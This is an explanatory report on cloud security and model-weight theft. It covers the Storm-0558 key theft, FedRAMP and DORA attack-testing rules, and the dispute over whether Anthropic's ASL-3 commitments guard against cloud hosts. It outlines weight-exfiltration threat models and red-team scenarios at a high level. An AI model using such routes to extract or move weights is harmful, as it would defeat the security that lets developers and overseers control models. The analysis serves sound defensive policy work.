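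The flaw in the mail system was harder to see from outside. A tester with a consumer account could have sent that account's token to business mail and studied the error message, which is roughly how Mollema found the actor token flaw two years later. But proving the flaw would have required a forged token. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tried to recreate the attack and couldn't forge a token because it didn't have the signing key. Microsoft could have given its own testers a key and asked them to find out which systems accepted tokens signed with it.

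The same exercise would have shown whether anyone at Microsoft noticed forged tokens. Some other providers had defences against them. Google, for example, told the Board that after the 2009 attacks it rebuilt its identity system to record tokens in a database as it issued them, wherever possible, so it could recognise any it had not issued. Microsoft had full-time red teams well before 2023, but it has not disclosed whether they had ever rehearsed the theft of a signing key.

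How the hackers obtained the key is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a red team would have found the same route. A team assigned to steal a signing key would at least have been looking in the right place.

The case for audits depends on what auditors have to check. The Board found that the US government's security requirements for cloud services did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. Microsoft could therefore have passed an audit against those requirements while the 2016 key was still active.

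Customers can test whether they would notice an intruder using valid credentials. CISA did something similar when it used legitimate tokens to copy the hackers' method of downloading email, and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the State Department's log. An AI developer could give its red team a valid administrator token, ask it to download a checkpoint, and see whether the security staff react. Microsoft already permits this test, which prepares the developer for a stolen signing key as well as a stolen password.

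### Rules that bind hired testers

Microsoft's current rules would bar a red team hired by a customer from repeating what Storm-0558 did. The team could not break into the device of an engineer who didn't work for its client. The rules also forbid using other people's credentials, so the team could not use that engineer's login token. It would have to stop at the first proof of a flaw, so it could not search Microsoft's internal documents. Nor could it open other customers' mailboxes to see how far the key reached.

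American law also forbids foreign hackers from doing all of this, but they seldom face an American court. They don't need Microsoft's consent, and if Microsoft closes an account, they can open another. They can also wait; the group was inside Microsoft's network two years before anyone saw it use the key.

Microsoft's rules do not bind Microsoft, which narrows the asymmetry. Its own red team can attack its engineers and signing systems, and it can let outsiders do the same. These testers can also start with source code, design documents or a working key, which a foreign intelligence service has to obtain for itself. But customers have no right to order such a test or see the results.

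Looser testing rules for customers would not have been a good remedy. If every Azure customer could attack Microsoft's engineers and use any credential it found, Microsoft would struggle to tell tests from real attacks, and testers would regularly come across other customers' data. Microsoft could instead have commissioned one thorough test and shared the results confidentially with large customers, which would have been safer and more likely to find these failures.

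### From email to model weights

The intrusion shows that at least one state-backed group has got through a provider layer to reach particular customers' data. The Board also mentions that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service reached Microsoft's corporate email, source code and internal systems in a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Both cases are known only because somebody detected them and made them public, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often states attack cloud providers rather than customers, or how often they succeed.

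Storm-0558 took email, not model weights. The Board found that the key could have given access to other Microsoft applications that failed to check tokens properly, but does not say whether these included the storage service where a developer might keep its checkpoints. A theft of weights should also be easier to notice, if someone is monitoring transfers, because the files are much larger. The State Department's 60,000 emails would total six gigabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes, an assumed but plausible figure, and a two-terabyte weights file is more than 300 times as large.

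A state may be able to steal a developer's weights by phishing careless staff, without attacking the cloud provider at all. When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried phishing and other methods to get back into the same mailboxes. The key had the advantage of working even against customers who had done nothing wrong, so the State Department could not have prevented the intrusion by managing its own accounts better.

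### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft has fixed the flaw in the mail system and replaced its other signing keys. It began a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. According to TechTarget, by September 2024 it was generating, storing and automatically replacing its token-signing keys in hardware security modules. These modules are tamper-resistant devices that can sign with a key without releasing it.

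Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company added further protections after its red team studied the signing systems. Microsoft also moved the consumer signing service onto virtual machines protected by confidential computing. It doesn't know how the hackers got the key, so it says only that these changes help against the methods "we suspect" they used.

Microsoft said that by November 2025 about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts had made the same move, and that its own systems were using standard libraries to check more than 94% of those accounts' tokens. It also reported checking a high proportion of critical tokens against its own records, the kind of defence that Google had described to the Board. Microsoft now keeps security logs for at least two years, although some of its services had not yet adopted the standard format.

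Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 28 objectives, five of them nearly complete. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three that had reached their target, three that were nearly complete and twelve that had made significant progress. If the total is still 28, about ten had made less progress.

High percentages are only partly reassuring, because Storm-0558 needed only one key and one service that failed to check it. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) argues that security foundations last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". That is sensible in general, but a single competent audit in 2022 would have found the key, which was by then a year past its retirement date.

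### Outside checks on the changes

Nearly all the evidence for these reforms comes from Microsoft. The Board had recommended that CISA check every year which of its suggested practices the major providers had adopted, and publish the results. The Board can't follow up because the government disbanded it in January 2025, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). As of that July, Just Security had found no sign that anyone had appointed new members.

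Joyce (2024), a former board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* of having seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security, but that was in April 2024, before most of the changes. Microsoft has also published the firmware for the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys inside its servers, along with evidence from an independent review. These cover only the chip, not the signing service as a whole.

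Government reviewers have found it hard to get details from Microsoft. From 2020 they examined GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, under FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. According to ProPublica, they asked for diagrams of how Microsoft encrypted Exchange Online data as it moved between servers, but never got the detail they wanted. In late 2024 they reported a "lack of confidence in assessing" the system's security but approved it, largely because agencies were already using it. A former reviewer said two assessment firms paid by Microsoft had privately admitted similar difficulties. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment.

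Microsoft blames the problem on the lack of a standard for such diagrams and says it supplied comprehensive documentation. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed and points out that independent assessors have examined the service, which also undergoes annual audits. The review was mainly about encryption and did not test the new protections for signing keys. But if the reviewers' account is right, a service can be audited every year while the people responsible for approving it still don't understand how it protects data.

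In July 2025, more than two years after Microsoft began the repairs that followed Storm-0558, the outside researcher Mollema found the actor token flaw in the same identity system.

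## Attack tests that governments require of cloud providers

A government can require tests of a cloud provider's hypervisor or signing systems as a condition of doing business, but a customer can't order them. The United States requires tests of cloud services that federal agencies use. The European Union requires them of large financial firms, and the tests can extend to the clouds those firms rent. Under both regimes, hired testers may attack provider layers that AWS, Microsoft and Google don't let ordinary customers test.

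### FedRAMP's attack paths

FedRAMP, the programme that approved Microsoft's GCC High, requires a cloud provider to hire a FedRAMP-recognised assessor to attack the service, following a plan that a federal official has approved. FedRAMP's test guidance (2022) made six attack paths mandatory. Two cover mobile apps and software that customers install on their own machines. The other four are closer to what a thief of model weights might try.

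| Path | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| From the internet to the provider's staff | Sends phishing emails to administrators and the managers who can influence them |
| From the internet to the cloud service | Attacks the exposed addresses, with firewalls bypassed |
| From a customer to the management systems | Starts with the highest permissions a customer can have, and tries to reach systems meant only for provider staff |
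| From one customer to another | Uses one full production tenancy to try to break into a second |

The customer-to-management path covers much of the control plane. On a cloud that rents out machines, it also includes the software a rented machine uses to communicate with the infrastructure beneath it.

FedRAMP required testers to try this path on live systems, because development copies are rarely identical to the real service. It also believed a production cloud should be resilient enough to withstand the test. A provider that feared serious damage could ask to skip a path, but a federal official had to agree, and the assessor could record the skipped path as a high-risk finding.

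The guidance also had assessors continue after first proving that a flaw existed, the point at which outsiders must stop under the providers' public rules. The assessors' goals included stealing credentials, moving between machines and copying data out, although FedRAMP accepted that no single test could cover everything. If several flaws could combine into a serious attack, the assessor had to describe the whole chain.

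The phishing test was much gentler. The provider had to let the emails through its filters, a web page immediately told victims it was a test, and the assessor had to destroy any passwords it collected. The results measure how many employees click, but not what an intruder could do with an administrator's password.

### What the yearly tests missed

According to *FedRAMP New Penetration Test Guidance*, by the assessor Coalfire, FedRAMP's 2022 revision dropped the requirement for a simulated attack from inside the provider's corporate network, which had always been hard to coordinate. Schellman, another assessor, quotes FedRAMP's earlier description, in which the tester starts from a compromised machine on that network and tries to reach the management systems.

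Storm-0558 started from much the same place when it attacked Microsoft in 2021. FedRAMP stopped requiring tests of that path in 2022, though assessors can still propose them, and it kept breaches of the corporate network on its list of threats to consider. Because the tests were still mandatory in 2021, requiring them again would not guarantee that testers find the weaknesses that state attackers find.

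The actor token flaw is further evidence of the tests' limits. It opened a path from one Microsoft customer to another. Assessors had to test such paths at least every 12 months, but the flaw remained until Mollema reported it in July 2025. The assessors may never have examined the old interface that contained the flaw, or they may have examined it and missed the flaw.

At least one report from these tests is publicly available online. Kratos SecureInfo's *Microsoft Azure Commercial Cloud Penetration Test Report* (2018), hosted on another company's website, describes a test of Azure from 2 October to 8 December 2017. The testers worked remotely from Virginia, so they did not try to enter a data centre. They followed the older guidance, which still included the path from the corporate network. The report is good evidence that outsiders have tested Azure under government rules, but it is more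 than eight years old and is of little use for judging the service that developers rent today.

### The red-team requirement

FedRAMP added red-team exercises to its requirements in May 2023 and began enforcing them in 2024, according to Schellman's *Recommendations For Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024). The provider can hire an assessor or another firm to run the exercise, or use its own staff. FedRAMP's help page *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises* states that an assessor must validate the plan and the report in every case.

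Microsoft could therefore submit an exercise by its internal red team, which can already go much further than a hired outsider. That would probably be more realistic than a short visit by an assessor, but less independent, because Microsoft would choose the target and grade its own defences. Under the requirement, somebody outside the company would still see the plan and the results.

### The 2026 overhaul

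In 2025 FedRAMP began moving to a new system, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the accompanying rules took effect on 4 July 2026 for new 20x certifications and will apply fully to the older system, Rev5, from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

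FedRAMP's new rules give providers much more control over attack tests. The earlier text, which still appears in Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)*, required a test at least once a year and referred providers to the guidance that contains the attack paths. Under the current text, *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, the provider decides how often to test and which systems to include.

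In *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), FedRAMP defends the change by arguing that a minimum tends to become a maximum. If a rule requires a task every 30 days, it says, providers commit to 30 days even when they do the task daily. This argument is sensible for automated scans, which cost little to repeat, but weaker for attack tests. Those are expensive and disruptive, so a provider that sets its own schedule has reasons to test less.

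FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) now lists penetration testing as one of several techniques that providers might use to detect vulnerabilities, along with scanning, bug bounties and others. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. In *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, the consultancy Elevate interprets them as replacing the fixed list of attack paths but still requiring penetration testing. FedRAMP's wording is looser, because it introduces the techniques with "such as", so a provider under FedRAMP 20x might argue that other methods are enough.

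Providers under Rev5 have less discretion over testing. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires their yearly assessments to cover penetration testing. In Classes C and D, the two highest, this must include testing by an independent team and red-team exercises. An assessor would presumably object if the last test were several years old. But FedRAMP intends 20x to replace Rev5 entirely, probably by 2029.

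The new rules also discourage providers from weakening their security to make testing easier. The 2022 guidance required providers to let testers past firewalls and email filters. Testing with these defences on is more realistic, but testers may spend most of their time trying to get past them and learn less about the systems inside. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules, New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports a broader criticism that providers may rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure.

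### Who sees FedRAMP's results

Federal officials used to get a full penetration test report as part of the assessment, but the new rules do not require a separate assessment report. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to report their detection work every month, but only recommends that they include a high-level overview of penetration tests. Providers must withhold details that would help an attacker, although FedRAMP can demand them for a review or an investigation.

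The assessment results go to FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service, so an AI developer that rents from the same cloud appears to have no right to them. A provider may sometimes share them if asked, since the Azure report ended up on a private company's website. A host that doesn't sell to federal agencies doesn't need FedRAMP approval, so the testing requirement may not cover some of the smaller companies that now supply AI developers.

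### Threat-led tests in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), DORA's article on testing, requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In this test, a red team attacks live systems under a regulator's supervision, using intelligence about real attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the technical standards, applies the requirement to the most important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and several other kinds of large firm. Regulators can exempt firms for which a test isn't justified.

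The test begins when the regulator notifies the firm. A small control team inside the firm manages the test without telling the staff who defend the firm's systems. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, and the control team chooses at least three attack scenarios. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed targets, called flags.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the next stage. In a test of a cloud provider, testers who failed to escape from a virtual machine could start again from the host and find out whether they could reach the storage service and whether anyone noticed.

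Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together. The firm sends the regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them, which has to include the root cause of each problem.

An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments and know about writing exploits, deceiving staff and breaking into buildings. Many respondents to the consultation on the draft standards complained that these requirements were too strict because so few qualified companies exist. The requirements are still far below what RAND expects of a leading state's best hackers, and two years of general testing experience would not prepare someone to repeat the Amsterdam attack.

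The budgets are also modest. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *RTS (EU) 2025/1190* says a test typically costs €150,000 to €500,000 and the whole process takes 9 to 14 months. Google pays $250,000 for a single escape from its hypervisor, so an ordinary bank's test is unlikely to have the budget to find a new one.

### Bringing the cloud provider into the test

Under DORA, if a bank's test includes systems that a cloud provider runs, the bank must take the necessary measures to ensure that the provider takes part. The bank's contract for critical services must also require the provider to cooperate. The bank remains legally responsible, but it has little leverage if a much larger provider delays.

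DORA allows pooled testing instead when an ordinary test could harm a provider's customers outside finance or expose their data. A large public cloud would easily meet that condition. The bank and the provider agree in writing that the provider will hire an external tester itself. One designated financial firm directs the test, several others join it, and it counts as the required test for all of them.

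In March 2024 the futures-industry association FIA (2024) complained that nobody had published comprehensive guidance on pooled tests, and that the draft standards didn't provide it either. The final standards fill some of the gap by explaining how regulators choose the designated firm and which regulator takes the lead. They also require at least one scenario in a pooled test to include the provider's relevant underlying systems, processes and technologies, so testers can't satisfy the rules by attacking only the banks' own accounts.

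There is no public report of a pooled test of a large cloud. This is only weak evidence that none has taken place, because the rules keep tests secret, encourage code names and send the findings to regulators. The standards took effect only in July 2025, and BAUER GROUP gives 17 January 2028 as the deadline for the first tests, so many firms may not have started.

EU authorities also supervise some providers directly. A 2024 regulation, reprinted in Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)* (2024), sets the criteria for designating a provider as critical to the financial system. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, inspect their sites and assess how they test their systems. They make non-binding recommendations, but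 can penalize a company that withholds information. Designation alone does not trigger a pooled test.

### Providers' reasons for restricting tests

Providers have good reason not to let every customer attack their infrastructure. A failed exploit could crash a machine that other companies depend on, and a successful one could expose those companies' data. The European Commission lists crashes, damaged systems and disclosure of data among the risks of threat-led tests, even when the testers are experienced.

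Pooling reduces the number of attempts and puts them under closer control, but this danger remains because the testers still attack live systems. The testers must have professional insurance and remove any malware they plant. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious disruption.

A real intruder could also hide among the tests. If a provider's security staff get used to alarms caused by authorised tests, they may be slow to react to a real intrusion. Frequent tests would also waste a lot of work, since hundreds of customers would attack the same hypervisor and report the same findings.

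Suppose 500 financial firms each ran a separate 12-week test of the same cloud every three years. On average, about 38 tests would be under way at any time. If the firms formed groups of 20, the number would fall to about two. These figures are invented, but they show why a provider might refuse 500 separate requests yet accommodate the same firms in groups. The provider's staff can also sit on a pooled test's control team, so they can quickly check whether an alarm came from the testers.

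FedRAMP also avoids repeated work: a company that builds its service on an already approved cloud generally doesn't have to retest the lower layers. An AI developer that sells a model to federal agencies through such a cloud could therefore pass its own penetration test without anyone testing the hypervisor. This is efficient if the original test was thorough, but every service built on the cloud inherits any flaws that test missed.

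Pooling makes the test less independent, because the provider hires the people who will attack it and might prefer less aggressive testers. The designated bank and the regulator limit this risk, and the regulator reviews the testers' qualifications and approves the plan. The bigger weakness is that pooling requires the provider's agreement. A provider that refuses is still contractually required to cooperate with each bank's separate test, which would probably be more trouble for it.

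### How the regimes compare

| | FedRAMP under the 2022 guidance | FedRAMP under the 2026 rules | Pooled test under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester skill | Certified team leader from a recognised assessor | No detailed standard in the testing rules | Minimum experience and earlier assignments |
| Scope | Six attack paths, on live systems | Provider decides | At least three scenarios, one of which includes the provider's underlying systems |
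| Independence | Provider pays the assessor; an official approves the plan | Independent testers for higher Rev5 classes; the provider may run red-team exercises | Provider hires the tester; a bank directs and a regulator supervises |
| Frequency | At least yearly | Provider decides, with yearly assessments | At least every three years |
| Disclosure | Full report to federal officials | Summaries to FedRAMP and agencies | Findings to the participating firms, with a summary to regulators |

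As designed, a pooled test most closely imitates a state attack on a cloud provider, because the testers get months to work, a specific goal and help when they are stuck. FedRAMP has a much longer record of running tests. An AI developer sees the results of either kind of test only if the provider chooses to share them.

### What applies to AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty falls on the developer even if a cloud provider such as Amazon owns the building. Most developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

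The security part of the code asks developers to state which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code's measures for checking defences include independent security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. A developer can commit to red-teaming, but the code doesn't oblige its cloud host to take part, whereas DORA's contract rules do oblige a bank's host to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the code as developers of their own models, so their commitments don't cover the weights that tenants store with them.

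California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. It requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders. A developer could comply by saying that it relies on a cloud provider's safeguards, even if no one had tested them.

Some general cybersecurity rules apply to the companies that host AI models. A 2024 EU regulation requires cloud and data-centre companies to have a policy for security testing, but they decide what to test and how often, based on their own risk assessments. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend regulation to large data centres, including those where AI developers rent space. That version of the bill did not itself require anyone to try to steal model weights as a test.

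AI developers could try to arrange a pooled test by contract without waiting for a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models on all three large clouds, so they share an interest in testing the layers underneath. But they compete with each other and, to some extent, with their hosts, so they might not want to share the findings. Banks compete too, but they have a regulator that can choose who directs the test, approve the plan and receive the results.

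## The dispute over Anthropic's security commitment and its cloud hosts

A developer that promises to protect its model weights is also making a promise about the companies that host them. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had probably broken such a promise. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand a kind of attacker that its own hosts could easily become. He did not claim that anyone had stolen the weights.

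### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties the company's precautions to how dangerous its models are. The version in force at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed it.

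The security half of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy sorted attackers into two groups.

| Anthropic promised protection against | Anthropic excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | States that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from previously unknown flaws |
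| Internal employees without access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders whom a state has compromised |

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained that ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that relatively few employees would be able to steal a model.

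Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The public summary of this work is one row of a table in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Partners must have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including audit logs, penetration testing and protections against insiders. Anthropic does not specify in the table who runs the penetration tests, which layers they cover or whether it sees the results.

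### Habryka's argument

Habryka's argument starts from the list of attackers that Anthropic promised to protect against. The list includes corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Those companies hold the weights. Habryka inferred this from the many cloud regions where customers could use Claude, and from Microsoft's announcement that it would offer Claude too. His inference is well supported, because in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic listed all three companies' clouds among the places where it served Claude Opus 4.6, a model that required ASL-3.

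Habryka argues that if a senior executive at a host ordered the theft, the host's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The team could alter the access logs or quietly redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Anthropic probably has no cameras in these buildings and no access logs that the host could not falsify. Even if it had both, it would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right servers.

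Habryka argues that a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without too much difficulty, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. As evidence, Habryka cites a paper in which Anthropic itself described the hardware protections that would make extraction much harder, which most data centres did not have.

Habryka concludes that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy, though not especially reckless. Habryka had long doubted that the policy would be much use for predicting Anthropic's priorities, and wanted to make this widely known, partly so that people would push for forms of governance that don't rely on companies keeping to such policies. In a postscript, Habryka adds a more serious suspicion, that security at Microsoft's data centres might be weak enough for ordinary criminals to get in, but is "really not confident" of this and offers little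 evidence. Microsoft's loss of a signing key in 2023 reflects badly on its identity service but isn't evidence about the physical security of its data centres.

Habryka dismisses one of the exclusions too quickly. Anthropic had excluded about ten non-state groups that can build new attacks from unknown flaws. Habryka replies that a host's team would not need such an attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google would run well past ten. But the exclusion depends on what a group can do, not on the method it uses, and Google employs some of the world's best people at finding unknown flaws. All three hosts could plausibly be among the ten, though neither of the Anthropic employees who replied used this defence.

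### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud. Clinton agreed that an exception for the hosts would have been a violation but said Anthropic had made none. Clinton could not discuss specific partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing, and accepted that if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

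Clinton's two answers are compatible, but the second makes the first less reassuring. Anthropic can apply the same protections everywhere even if it designed none of them to stop the cloud host's own management.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the argument about insiders more fully. He considered Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope because people at a host who have access to the weights are insiders too. He argued that anyone with authorised access is hard to defend against, whoever employs them, and that Anthropic has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. He also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then. He thought the main worry at that level of capability was terrorists, and that a theft by Amazon would hardly help them.

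The dispute mixes three questions: what Anthropic promised, whether a cloud host would try to steal the model weights, and whether it would succeed. A penetration test could help answer only some of them.

### Who counts as an insider

Habryka replied that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive in exchange for a promise not to use them, and a theft by that executive would not breach the policy.

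Karnofsky cited the definition of an insider from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which is broad enough to cover vendors with authorised access. Habryka had asked somewhere between five and fifteen people, along with Claude and Gemini, and reported that they favoured the narrow reading. The chatbots' agreement adds little, since they had only the same ambiguous text. RAND's report, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance, gives company employees as an example of insiders. A commenter on Habryka's post pointed out that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insider threats.

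The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote defining the two kinds of insider to the words "internal employees", and it justified the May revision by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. However, Anthropic also requires partners, in its table, to protect against insiders, which presumably means the partners' own staff and so fits Karnofsky's reading. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion fits his reading too, because a theft by Google would not by itself put an unguarded model in the hands of thousands of people.

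Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 a reader would expect. Karnofsky denied that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and said that most of the people the definition covered worked at Anthropic.

This reply shifted the argument to the policy's definition of sophisticated insiders, which is based on access to systems that process weights. A data-centre manager could well have that access. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not find out why Anthropic had worded the definition differently.

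| Person at the host | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's clarified reading |
|---|---|---|
| Has authorised access to the weights | Anthropic promised protection | Excluded as a sophisticated insider |
| Can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | Anthropic promised protection | Anthropic promised protection |

Most of the people Habryka had in mind are in the second row, including executives without authorised access. The two therefore ended up largely agreeing that Anthropic had promised to withstand these people, but they still disagreed about whether it could. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but Karnofsky had not vetted the partners' controls and did not know all the details.

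Another participant in the thread that Clinton joined raised a different problem with the exclusion. Criminals commonly break in by hacking an employee and using their access. If Anthropic's defences can't stop employees who have access to the weights, they may not stop a criminal using one of those employees' accounts, even though Anthropic promised protection against criminals.

Only Anthropic could settle what the policy meant. Under version 2.2, its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, resolved any unintended ambiguity, which the company aimed to clarify in the next update. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major hosts, a different word, or at least a definition. Karnofsky promised to push for a clarification or a revision.

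### Whether a host would try

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would attempt something like it within a year. These guesses are hard to check because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught stealing the weights would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and that executives would go to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for less potential gain, and sketched a case in which the theft might look attractive. In it, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The theft is then worth about 3% of the share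 price, so it is profitable on average only if getting caught would lower the price by less than about 30%. This calculation leaves out the prison sentences and the tens of billions of dollars that Anthropic has agreed to pay each host.

A host's management therefore seems unlikely to steal the weights. But Habryka's argument does not depend on how likely such a theft is, because Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams in general, not just those with a strong motive.

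A foreign state could exploit the same access by bribing or placing a single technician, and the risk to Microsoft's share price would not deter it. Anthropic excluded that attack from its security commitment on any reading of the policy. Even if Habryka is entirely right, Anthropic never promised to withstand an operation like the one that used Microsoft's signing key.

### What a penetration test could settle

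One commenter in the thread replied to Habryka that AWS's Nitro servers give operators no way to log in or read customers' data, and that NCC Group had independently validated this. Physical access to a server would therefore not necessarily let someone extract data from it.

The answer is reasonable if the attacker is a lone administrator, but much weaker if the attacker is a team with executive backing. NCC Group's review excluded physical security and gave no assurance about changes that AWS might later make, and an executive who ordered a theft could order such a change. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights from a typical rack. That is plausible, but Habryka had not tested it either.

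A test could replace some of this guesswork. With the host's consent, a red team could use a technician's badge and an administrator's account to try to remove a worthless file the size of the weights from a running accelerator server. If the team succeeded, Anthropic would know that its protection against the host's ordinary staff had failed. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the protection works, since another team might know a better method. The test would also show how quickly someone noticed the attempt, which affects how tempting a real theft would be.

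No such test can fully imitate dishonest management. The executives under suspicion are the ones who authorise the test, and they could behave well during it, then switch off the alarms a month later. To rule that out, Anthropic would need evidence that the host cannot forge, produced by the hardware.

A penetration test also can't show what "insider" means or whether Amazon's executives are tempted to steal. Anthropic could define "insider" with a sentence in its policy.

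### The 2026 policy and risk reports

Anthropic left the meaning unsettled in the report it published three months later, in February 2026. It still included corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined in almost the same words as before. It acknowledged that stopping these insiders and the most capable states would require more security than it had achieved.

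The report lists ten notable security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a second employee's approval for access to weights, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects requests from unapproved networks. Most of these restrict Anthropic's own staff or someone who has stolen their credentials, and would do little against someone who reads a server's memory through the cloud provider's underlying systems. Anthropic also relies on the cloud's own policy system to keep weights out of unapproved storage, so the host runs the software that enforces that rule.

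According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept the same scope in its next report, published in August, and stated that no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with new attack chains. Anthropic also warned that its weights are becoming more exposed as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. This is close to Habryka's premise that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the caveats concern the hosts.

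Meanwhile, Anthropic had rewritten the policy. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its goals for better security are in a separate roadmap, and it describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. This makes it harder for a critic who finds a security gap at a cloud host to argue that Anthropic has breached its commitments.

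For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, roughly RAND's SL4. The recommendation would not require companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic were both under such a regime, Anthropic could leave Google's management out of its threat model. This exception resembles the one Habryka suggested, but it depends on a regime that governments have yet to create.

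### Outside review

Version 2.2 of the policy required plans for audits of Anthropic's security. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent tests by renowned red-teamers. Its May 2025 report described outside testers who carry out simulated attacks on its infrastructure and products. The testers would still need each host's permission to test systems outside Anthropic's tenancies.

The 2026 policy adds outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and has redactions that prevent the public from judging its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company's governance, has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's (2026) version history. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next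 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

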